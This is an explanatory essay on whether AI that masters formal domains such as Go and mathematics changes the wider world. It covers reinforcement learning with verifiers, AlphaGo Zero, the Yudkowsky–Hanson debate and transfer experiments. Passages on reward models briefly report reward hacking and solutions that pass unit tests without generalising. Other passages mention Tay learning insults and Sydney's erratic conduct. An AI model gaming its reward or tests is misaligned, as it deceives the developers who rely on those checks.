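# Does AI confined to abstract domains affect the world differently from AI embedded in society?

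## What "confined" and "embedded" mean for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that requires thought when people do it. Some of these systems handle only abstract problems, such as a chess position or a theorem, while others sort hospital patients, answer customers or help run a firm. People in the field have long disagreed about whether success at abstract work predicts large effects everywhere else.

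On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. It is one of hundreds of open problems solved with AI assistance since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. AI models also do very well on coding tests. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects so far on American productivity and jobs. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

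Timing explains a little of this. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the US central bank, did most of their analysis in June, before the autumn's results in mathematics. But they note that models were already completing longer and longer programming tasks by June.

A natural explanation is that the AI was confined to mathematics, which is self-contained, and would have to be embedded in the economy to affect it. That may well be right, but "confined" can refer to three different properties of a system, and an argument that is sound about one can be wrong about another. Knowing roughly how these systems learn helps distinguish the three.

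### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. During training, software compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that word more likely. After enough repetitions over a very large body of human writing, the model can produce text one fragment at a time. With further training, a language model such as Claude can hold a conversation or write code.

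In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a scoring rule returns a number, and the training software makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In chess, the score can be the result of the game, and the opponent can be a copy of the system itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play better than any human through this kind of self-play. Developers train language models in a similar way by having a model attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that a verifier accepts. A verifier is any program or procedure that can check an answer reliably and with little computation. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't require a person to mark the answers, but it only works on problems that a machine can mark.

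### Training source, reach and uptake

"Confined" can describe what a system learned from. AlphaZero started with little more than a description of the game, so its training included nothing about human life. A language model learns from human writing and retains human facts, habits and mistakes, even if its developers later use it only for algebra.

"Confined" and "embedded" can also describe a system's reach, meaning what it can observe and act on. A program whose only output is a legal chess move has almost no reach, however well it plays. Reach depends on what people connect a model to, such as a web browser, a payment account or a robot arm, so people can extend it without retraining the model.

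Another factor is uptake, meaning whether anyone acts on the system's outputs. Doctors, managers and customers decide this, usually one at a time, rather than engineers at the design stage. Uptake can be high even when reach is almost nil.

The table below places five systems by these properties. The agent in the last row is hypothetical.

| System | Training source | Reach | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
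| Chess program | Confined: games against itself | Confined: sees a board, outputs legal moves | Mostly confined: a move changes only the game |
| Theorem prover (a language model plus a proof checker) | Embedded: human writing, then practice on checkable problems | Confined: sees a problem, outputs code that the checker accepts or rejects | Partly embedded: mathematicians build on the results |
| Chatbot | Embedded: human writing | Mostly confined: reads and writes text in a conversation | Varies: users may follow a reply or ignore it |
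| Hospital alarm that flags patients | Embedded: records that hospital staff made | Confined: sees a patient's record, outputs an alert | Embedded: staff examine and treat patients because of it |
| Agent with a bank account and email | Embedded: human writing, then practice at office tasks | Embedded: reads and sends messages, moves money | Embedded: payees and correspondents respond |

The hospital alarm is the row that fits the simple picture least. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool could only raise an alert. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute that it looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.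 One of its training inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool was partly relying on diagnoses that had already been made. It had hardly any reach but a great deal of uptake, and the fault lay in the training source.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a very different arrangement. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. The product was a file of code. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, published before anyone had verified the result, says the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, but that a correct proof would at once confirm a large body of mathematics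 that people had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. Uptake is therefore large within mathematics and very small outside it for now.

Chatbots further complicate the distinction. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", produced only text, but it behaved erratically in extended conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. Users were free to go beyond what had been tested, while a chess program's opponent can make only legal moves, however unexpected.

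One language model could occupy three of the five rows, as theorem prover, chatbot or agent, without any change to its weights. Confinement, in the sense of reach or uptake, is therefore a property of how a model is set up and used. Someone who watches a model prove theorems learns something about the model, but nothing about how it would behave if a firm later connected it to the firm's accounts.

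Strictly defined, a confined system is an AI that works only on problems in a formal domain (a field with fixed rules and checkable answers) and can act on nothing outside it. An embedded system is an AI that takes part in the work or decisions of people and organisations, so that its outputs change what happens. The two words are not opposites, because confinement depends on what a system can act on, while embedding depends on whether people use what it produces. A general chatbot that everybody ignores is neither confined nor embedded, and a confined theorem prover is also embedded once a software company uses its proofs to decide which code to ship.

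### Formal domains, capability and impact

Chess, theorem proving and much of programming are formal domains. Lean, the programming language in which Alpöge released his proof, shows how machine checking works. A mathematician or a model writes an argument as code. A small core program, the kernel, then tests the steps against basic logical axioms and rejects any that do not follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines, more than any person could digest, and the checkers went through it within about a day.

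People still have to do part of the job. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof. This human judgement is a small task compared with the proof in mathematics, but it can be most of the work in a law office, because reasonable lawyers disagree about how to draft a filing and there is no correct version for a machine to compare it with.

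Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Impact is change in what people, firms, states or the physical world do. Test scores are evidence of capability, not impact, and sometimes they are weak evidence even of capability. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this score is a poor guide to whether GPT-4 can practise law, because the exam emphasises recalling memorised knowledge, which language models do well, over skills that a standardised test can hardly measure.

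Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A chess program has superhuman capability at chess but no power, while an official of ordinary ability with a large budget has a good deal of power. Questions about whether AI will transform the economy or escape control are about power, so answering them from a capability score requires further assumptions.

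Transfer is one of those assumptions. It means that training on one kind of task causes improvement at another. The economist Robin Hanson observes on his blog Overcoming Bias that people who learn mathematics best tend to be good at learning many other hard things. That could be because able people do well at everything they try, in which case studying algebra didn't make them better managers. Similarly, if a model improves at law and mathematics in the same month, the cause may not be transfer, since its developers may have trained it on both.

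Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, as a warehouse robot does and a chatbot does not. Social embedding means learning and acting as a participant in a human community, with its language, practices and obligations. This is a stricter condition than being an embedded system. Epic's alarm was embedded in the hospital because staff acted on it, but it was not socially embedded, because it had no obligations to anyone and could not learn from a nurse explaining its repeated mistakes.

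Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows across firms and institutions, including the changes in organisation, law and habit that this requires. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI would show what the methods can do, but the productivity figures also depend on innovation, adoption and diffusion.

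### Two opposed theses

One view, which may be called the early-sign thesis, is that success in formal domains is an early sign of general power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues along these lines in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He discusses a DeepMind program that reached a superhuman level at the board game Go after three days of self-play, without studying any human games. He grants that Go is a closed system and that the program "clearly isn't a general AI". But DeepMind discarded centuries of accumulated human Go knowledge and got a stronger player, and he takes this as evidence that such knowledge will not hold back rapid gains elsewhere. He reacted similarly to Alpöge's announcement, calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced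 AI", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The integration thesis holds that an AI system's success in formal domains shows little until people build the system into society. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They intend their argument to hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it.

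Whether skill transfers out of formal domains is a separate question from whether a system with broad skills changes the world quickly or has to wait for diffusion. Hanson, who also expects change to take decades, relies mainly on limited transfer. On Overcoming Bias, he bets that an AI that advanced rapidly in mathematics and coding could not learn most other tasks much faster. Strong evidence of transfer would damage his case but leave most of Narayanan and Kapoor's intact. The early-sign thesis seems to require both that skill transfers and that broadly skilled systems change the world quickly, at least if "power" means the ability to change things and not just to pass harder tests.

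Both the integration thesis and the early-sign thesis predict strong AI performance in mathematics alongside a nearly unchanged economy, though the early-sign thesis predicts this only for the period before the wider effects arrive, so seeing this combination does not settle which is right. More specific commitments would distinguish them better. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interest. Yudkowsky thinks his opponents now depend on the assumption that some facts about the world are so hard to learn that even a very fast mind could not learn them quickly. He wants them to write this assumption down and keep watching for evidence that it is false.

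## Why AI masters games and formal problems first

How fast a machine can learn a subject depends a good deal on how easily it can try something and find out whether it worked. In the board game Go, this is very easy. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so no computer could search them all, yet a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

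"First" needs a qualification, because language models could write passable essays well before they could do advanced mathematics. They learned to write by imitating human text, without any verifier. But AI first outperformed every person in games, and imitation is a poor way to reach that level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares a network trained to predict human experts' moves with one trained purely by self-play. The first network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training.

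### What makes Go easy to practise

Because the rules of Go are complete, a program can list every legal move in any position and work out exactly what the board will look like afterwards. It can therefore look ahead before it has learned anything. Complete rules also make it possible to simulate the game perfectly, so whatever a program learns in simulation holds in a match against a person. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that the celebrated results had all come from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world".

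Both players see the whole board, which game theorists call perfect information, so a program can reason forward from the current position without guessing what is hidden. This helps but isn't essential. Poker players hide their cards, yet in 2017 a program called Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play.

Games are also short. AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught program, took about 0.4 seconds per move in training, so a 200-move game lasted about 80 seconds. Shorter games give a program more results to learn from in the same time. Fewer decisions lead to each result, so it is easier to tell which ones helped or hurt.

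Games also end with a clear winner, so a program can score the result as +1 or −1 without asking a person. Most goals outside games are harder to write down. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay to engage people on Twitter. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that Tay learned racist insults were the best way to engage them. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot in less than a day.

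### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero begins with a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. The network takes in a board position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Because the adjustable numbers are initially set at random, p and v are meaningless at first.

Before each move the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a line of moves and replies from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went through that move. U is a bonus for exploring:

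U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. The bonus is large for a move with a high P that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit to that move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there, and the program averages that estimate into the Q of every move on the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using p.

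The program then plays a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues to the end, where the rules give the result z. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible over many stored positions:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term with z and v is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The term with π and p is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The last term penalises extreme values of the adjustable numbers θ, to keep the network from memorising games. Every so often the program plays 400 games between the new network and the best one so far, and adopts the new one if it wins more than 55 per cent.

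The loop works because the network learns to predict immediately what previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions. The roboticist Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo with AI coding tools, cautions in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eric Jang*) that this improvement isn't guaranteed. If the network's estimates of who is winning are bad, the search spreads the errors and can recommend worse moves than the network's first prediction. The game's result, z, can correct those estimates because it comes from the rules and not from the network. Jang suggests playing some games to the end even when one side looks lost, so that the network keeps learning how such positions finish.

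After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 when it played the network's first guess without searching. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins three games in four. So even after training, much of its strength came from using the exact rules of Go to look ahead.

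The self-play method that mastered Go also works in games that suit neural networks less well. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and mostly concern neighbouring points, whereas a chess pawn moves only forward and a queen can cross the board in one move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, showed this with AlphaZero, which dropped the tricks that exploited Go's symmetry. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It did equally well at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The algorithm carried over from game to game, but the learned skill did not, because the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each.

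### Verifiers for mathematics and code

Mathematics has no opponent to play against, so a verifier has to determine whether an answer is correct. Developers previously trained language models with a "reward model", a second network that predicts how people would rate a reply. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced it with a verifier and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verifier can compare a number with an answer key, run unit tests (small programs that check whether code produces the right output), or pass a proof to a checker such as Lean.

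*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a model called R1-Zero. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward for accuracy depended only on the answer. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its reasoning also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, though nobody had shown the model worked examples at this stage.

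DeepSeek's method scores attempts against each other. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and the verifier accepts four. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

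This feedback is less precise than what AlphaGo Zero received. Search gave AlphaGo Zero a better target at every move, including the moves of games it lost. A language model is graded once on an attempt that may run to more than 100,000 fragments of text, so training reinforces the useless fragments of a correct attempt along with the useful ones. Tree search has been hard to apply to language models. Jang explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a Go search can return to the same few hundred moves and count visits, while a language model will almost never produce the same step of reasoning twice. A half-finished argument is also much harder to judge than a half-finished game.

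Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, calculates how little an untrained model learns from being told only whether its answer is right. His example is a model that must complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. If training shows it the right word, it gains log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. If it has to guess and is told only "right" or "wrong", it gains about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess was almost certain to be wrong. A model that guesses right half the time gains one bit per guess. Verifiable rewards are therefore most useful for a model that can already solve some of the problems, which explains why developers apply them after training on human text. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes rewards as especially sparse in unfamiliar domains or styles of reasoning.

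DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closer to the original loop. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat a proof in Lean as a kind of one-player game. Each move is a short command that changes what remains to be proved. Lean computes the result exactly, and a tree search explores the options. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the competition's hardest, but it needed days of computation, while contestants have hours. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from existing material. Its developers trained it first on about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical text, and then on proof steps that people had written.

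### The cost of a trial

The DeepMind papers give enough detail to calculate how fast practice can go.

| Training run | Self-play games | Time | Games per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days | 19 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 172 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 556 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 1,358 |

The speed came largely from running many copies of the simulator in parallel, which anyone with enough hardware can do. Each AlphaGo Zero game took 80 seconds, so the system must have had about 1,500 games in progress at once to finish 19 every second. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised processors in nine hours, which would have taken one processor about five years.

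Nobody can copy patients to speed up clinical trials. If the world completed 10,000 trials a year, a round number chosen only for illustration, it would complete 100,000 in a decade. AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about an hour and a half. The comparison overstates Go's advantage, since a game yields one result and a trial may follow thousands of people. Medical researchers also start with theories about the body, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves.

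The number of sequential rounds is probably a fairer measure, because learning requires using one result to choose the next attempt. AlphaGo Zero played in batches of 25,000 games, so its 4.9 million games make about 196 rounds, one every 22 minutes. If a clinical trial takes two years, only five can follow one another in a decade, and 196 would take nearly four centuries. A government that tries one economic policy change a year and waits for the outcome gets ten rounds in a decade. More computing power would not shorten these waits unless it produced a simulation good enough to replace some of the trials. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably will not, and should not, allow anyone to scale up experiments on people quickly for AI development.

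### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a slow loop is the self-driving car. They see the same cycle as in AlphaZero's self-play: better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone, and its training took a few hours. Cars took more than two decades because crashes are dangerous, so developers could not safely expand each round very far beyond the last.

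The loop eventually produced a working service. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in a number of cities, although people still do most of the driving everywhere. This gives some support to both the early-sign thesis and the integration thesis, because the task proved learnable despite hidden information, bad weather and unpredictable cyclists, but safety limited how fast the learning could go.

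It is less clear how far the two-decade timeline applies to office work, where mistakes are much less likely to kill someone than they are in driving. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that mistakes in even booking travel or answering customers are serious enough that an AI agent cannot simply learn by trial and error on the job. That seems right for learning from scratch. But a system that already has most of the skill, from human text or from practice in a simulator, would need fewer real-world trials, and we can't tell from their comparison how many fewer.

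### Where formal benchmarks stand

AI has recently improved very fast in formal domains. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the set in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Checking answers by program is unreliable when the answer key contains errors.

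ARC-AGI-3 removes one of the advantages that Go offers, because its small game-like environments come without instructions and a player has to work out the rules and the goal while playing. People can solve all of them, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.5 per cent around the test's release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports two results from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other models.

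These results make part of an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues out of date. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their view that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games and depend on elaborate software built around them for the games they do play. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the surrounding software still matters a great deal, but 62.7 per cent is not a surprisingly bad score. Togelius and colleagues also set the harder standard of learning any new video game in the tens of hours that a skilled person needs. ARC-AGI-3's environments are much smaller than such games. They are also still formal problems, even though the player doesn't know the rules, because they run on an exact simulator that registers success automatically.

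### Whether the boundary moves

People have already moved the boundary of the formal domains. Even Go needed some preparation. Human players normally stop when both agree who owns which territory, and they play on if they disagree. A computer can't rely on agreement, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that scores every final position mechanically. It sometimes credits a player with points that human players would consider lost, but it lets millions of games end without a referee.

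Mathematics needed much more work. People had to build Lean and its library, and even then they had written far too few problems in Lean for a program to practise on. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations were presumably inaccurate, but a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Togelius and colleagues similarly see programming as a game with clear rules and immediate feedback from tests.

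Training AI is harder when the check only approximates what people want. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models whose solutions pass verification but fail to generalise. For example, a program can pass every unit test and still break on an input the tests left out. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) identifies rule-based rewards' inability to scale to complex tasks as a key limitation. A learned reward model is the obvious alternative, but a system in training can find replies that the reward model scores highly and people don't want, which researchers call reward hacking.

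DeepSeek's choices show the trade-off. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training to prevent reward hacking. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero was weak at writing and answering open questions. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added human-style examples and, in the last stage, a reward model for helpfulness and safety. Training can therefore extend to tasks whose answers a program can't check, though the reward signal for those tasks is easier to exploit.

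Whether AI can master a field as it has mastered games depends on what the field lacks. Drug testing already has a good verifier, since clinical trials show fairly clearly whether a treatment works. It lacks speed and a simulator, and a sufficiently accurate model of the human body would supply both, at least in part. In legal drafting, a model can produce a thousand versions of a filing in an afternoon, but there is no verifier to pick the best, and a faster computer would not provide one.

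## Whether skill gained in formal domains carries over to other work

Legal drafting has no verifier, but a model might get better at it by practising mathematics if some of what it learns carries over. This would be transfer of a learned skill, in which training in one field improves a system's performance in another without practice there. Transfer of a method only means that developers can retrain the same algorithm in a new field, as DeepMind did when it trained separate AlphaZero networks for Go, chess and shogi.

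The method that works so well in Go and mathematics needs a verifier, so it doesn't help much with legal drafting. The early-sign thesis therefore depends mostly on whether learned skill carries over. Hanson doubts that it carries over far, and he and Yudkowsky were arguing about this long before language models could do mathematics.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In his original debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that "architecture", the basic design of a learning system, mattered much compared with the knowledge people have accumulated about each domain. He expected many companies to build specialised components and sell them to each other, so that no single AI project could get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that humans seem to have a better architecture than chimpanzees, and that this made a big difference. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain, which came from humans becoming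 able to accumulate culture.

In 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, partly because it discarded human Go knowledge. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two and no hand-designed features, and DeepMind did not need a market full of component suppliers to build it. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted he had lost money betting against progress that fast.

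Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another in a long line of simple general tools. Computer scientists already had superhuman ways to sort lists and to fit statistical models to data. These tools are useful in many domains but did not bring anyone close to general intelligence. Most software problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad.

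AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about whether learned skill transfers, because its network only ever played Go. It does support Yudkowsky's narrower point that human expertise is no barrier to a machine that can practise in a perfect simulator. Language models are closer to the broad systems Hanson wanted to examine, and they provide some evidence for each side. One network can write essays, code and proofs without a separate component for each, which fits poorly with the idea of a market of specialised parts. But it learned to do so from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson said would matter.

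In a more recent essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson restates the disagreement as a question about how many dimensions intelligence has. If it has only a few, an AI that became superb at a few subjects would easily learn almost everything else, but if it has many, developers will have to put a lot of effort into each kind of work separately. He connects this to why some people are smarter than others. He bets that they have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large library of particular methods that everyone inherits, but faster and more reliably. The alternative is that they have a few better general methods for learning.

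Hanson argues that mathematics is more useful for finding able people than for training people for other work. His example is a country that trains its students only in mathematics. If it gave the best students the most important jobs, things might go pretty well, because mathematical ability is easy to judge and goes along with ability at other hard tasks. But the country would not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical consulting to the world, because world demand is too small and too little of the skill carries over to other professions.

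Even if Hanson is right that practice in mathematics does little for other skills, an AI's other skills could still improve faster than he expects. Developers can build a larger model or run it for longer, and either could improve its work in many fields at once. A student's brain can't be enlarged, so the analogy with students may offer less reassurance about AI.

### A small model of transfer

A simple formula makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose that a system's skill in a domain is

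skill = λ × g + u

where g is a general factor that the system brings to every domain, λ is how heavily the domain relies on g, and u is skill specific to that domain. Training can change g, u or both. Suppose λ is 0.8 for mathematics and 0.6 for legal drafting, and that a round of mathematics training raises the mathematics score by 20 points. All the numbers are invented.

| | Training raises mostly g | Training raises mostly u |
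|---|---|---|
| Change in g | +20 | +2.5 |
| Change in u for mathematics | +4 | +18 |
| Change in mathematics skill | 0.8 × 20 + 4 = +20 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 18 = +20 |
| Change in legal drafting skill | 0.6 × 20 = +12 | 0.6 × 2.5 = +1.5 |

The mathematics result is the same in both cases, but legal drafting improves eight times as much in one as in the other. So we can't tell which case we are in from a mathematics score, however high. Someone would have to test the same system on legal drafting. The early-sign thesis is right only if the results look something like the middle column, while Hanson expects something like the right-hand one.

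The model is too simple in at least two ways. Training in mathematics can lower u for law, if the system forgets things, and this could hide a gain in g. There could also be several general factors. One might help with any task that has exact rules, while another helps with working out what a client wants. Mathematics training might raise the first a great deal and leave the second unchanged. Testing the system on programming would then show a lot of transfer, but it wouldn't show whether the system had improved at legal drafting. Most of the experiments below are open to this objection, because they test models on other problems with checkable answers.

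### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly elsewhere. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some.

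Different developers had built those models from different data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and was rewarded only for correct final answers. Others learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, for the reinforcement learning copy and the imitation copy that was best at mathematics.

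| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Huan and colleagues summarise results like these with a Transferability Index. They compute the gain on each test as a fraction of the original score, average these fractions within a group of four tests, divide by the average for mathematics, and multiply by 100. An index of 50 would mean that the group's average proportional gain was half that of mathematics. On other reasoning tests, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.6 and the better copy trained by imitation scored 68.6. On tests that need little reasoning, such as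 following instructions, they scored 29.3 and −41.2 respectively.

The 79.6 figure probably overstates how much skill carried over. It comes mostly from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the untrained model scored 10.7 per cent and every trained copy scored between 65 and 70, including copies that had become worse at programming. Because such different training produced such similar gains, I think the copies learned to give answers in a usable form, rather than gaining planning skill from algebra.

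Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15. A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because that gain is the denominator. The weaker imitation copy has the highest index, 741.5.

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but less than 3 on medical questions and less than 1 in following instructions. These gains look more like the effect of a factor shared by technical subjects than of one shared by all tasks. The results give the early-sign thesis moderate support within formal domains and very little outside them.

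Huan and colleagues also looked at why the two methods differ. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, so it changes the model relatively little. It most changed the use of words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So". Imitation makes the model write more like another model, and it changed the use of many words unrelated to the task. In terms of the formula, imitation raised u for mathematics and lowered it for several other domains.

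### Training on puzzles and games

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of over 100 puzzle generators, each with its own verifier. They trained a small model on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on the others. Practice on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 24 to 53 per cent and its geometry score from 1 to 23 per cent. Practice on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, but practice on algebra raised its games score by less than 1 point. Both algebra and games practice slightly lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text.

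The model trained on games gained 22 points in algebra even though it barely improved at the games themselves, so it probably picked up something basic, such as working in steps or giving its answer in the expected format. The gain also depends heavily on the starting model. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two similar models on their mathematical puzzles, one gained 9.7 points on MATH, a standard test, and the other gained 1.1.

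Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, ran a better-controlled experiment with a model that takes images and text. They trained it on Snake, an arcade game, and on a puzzle about how far an object has been rotated. Its average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent on visual mathematics tests and from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent on geometry. Training on Snake with moves labelled "correct" at random produced almost no improvement, so the gains did not come only from practice at answering questions. Imitation did harm here too. A copy of the model trained to imitate Snake moves fell to 38.0 per cent in mathematics and 32.1 per cent in geometry.

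Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions. The rotation puzzle helped most with questions about angles and lengths. The learned skill did transfer, but it seems to have done so through several narrow skills that a game shares with a particular kind of problem. Hanson's view that intelligence has many dimensions predicts this pattern better than the view that it is a single general factor.

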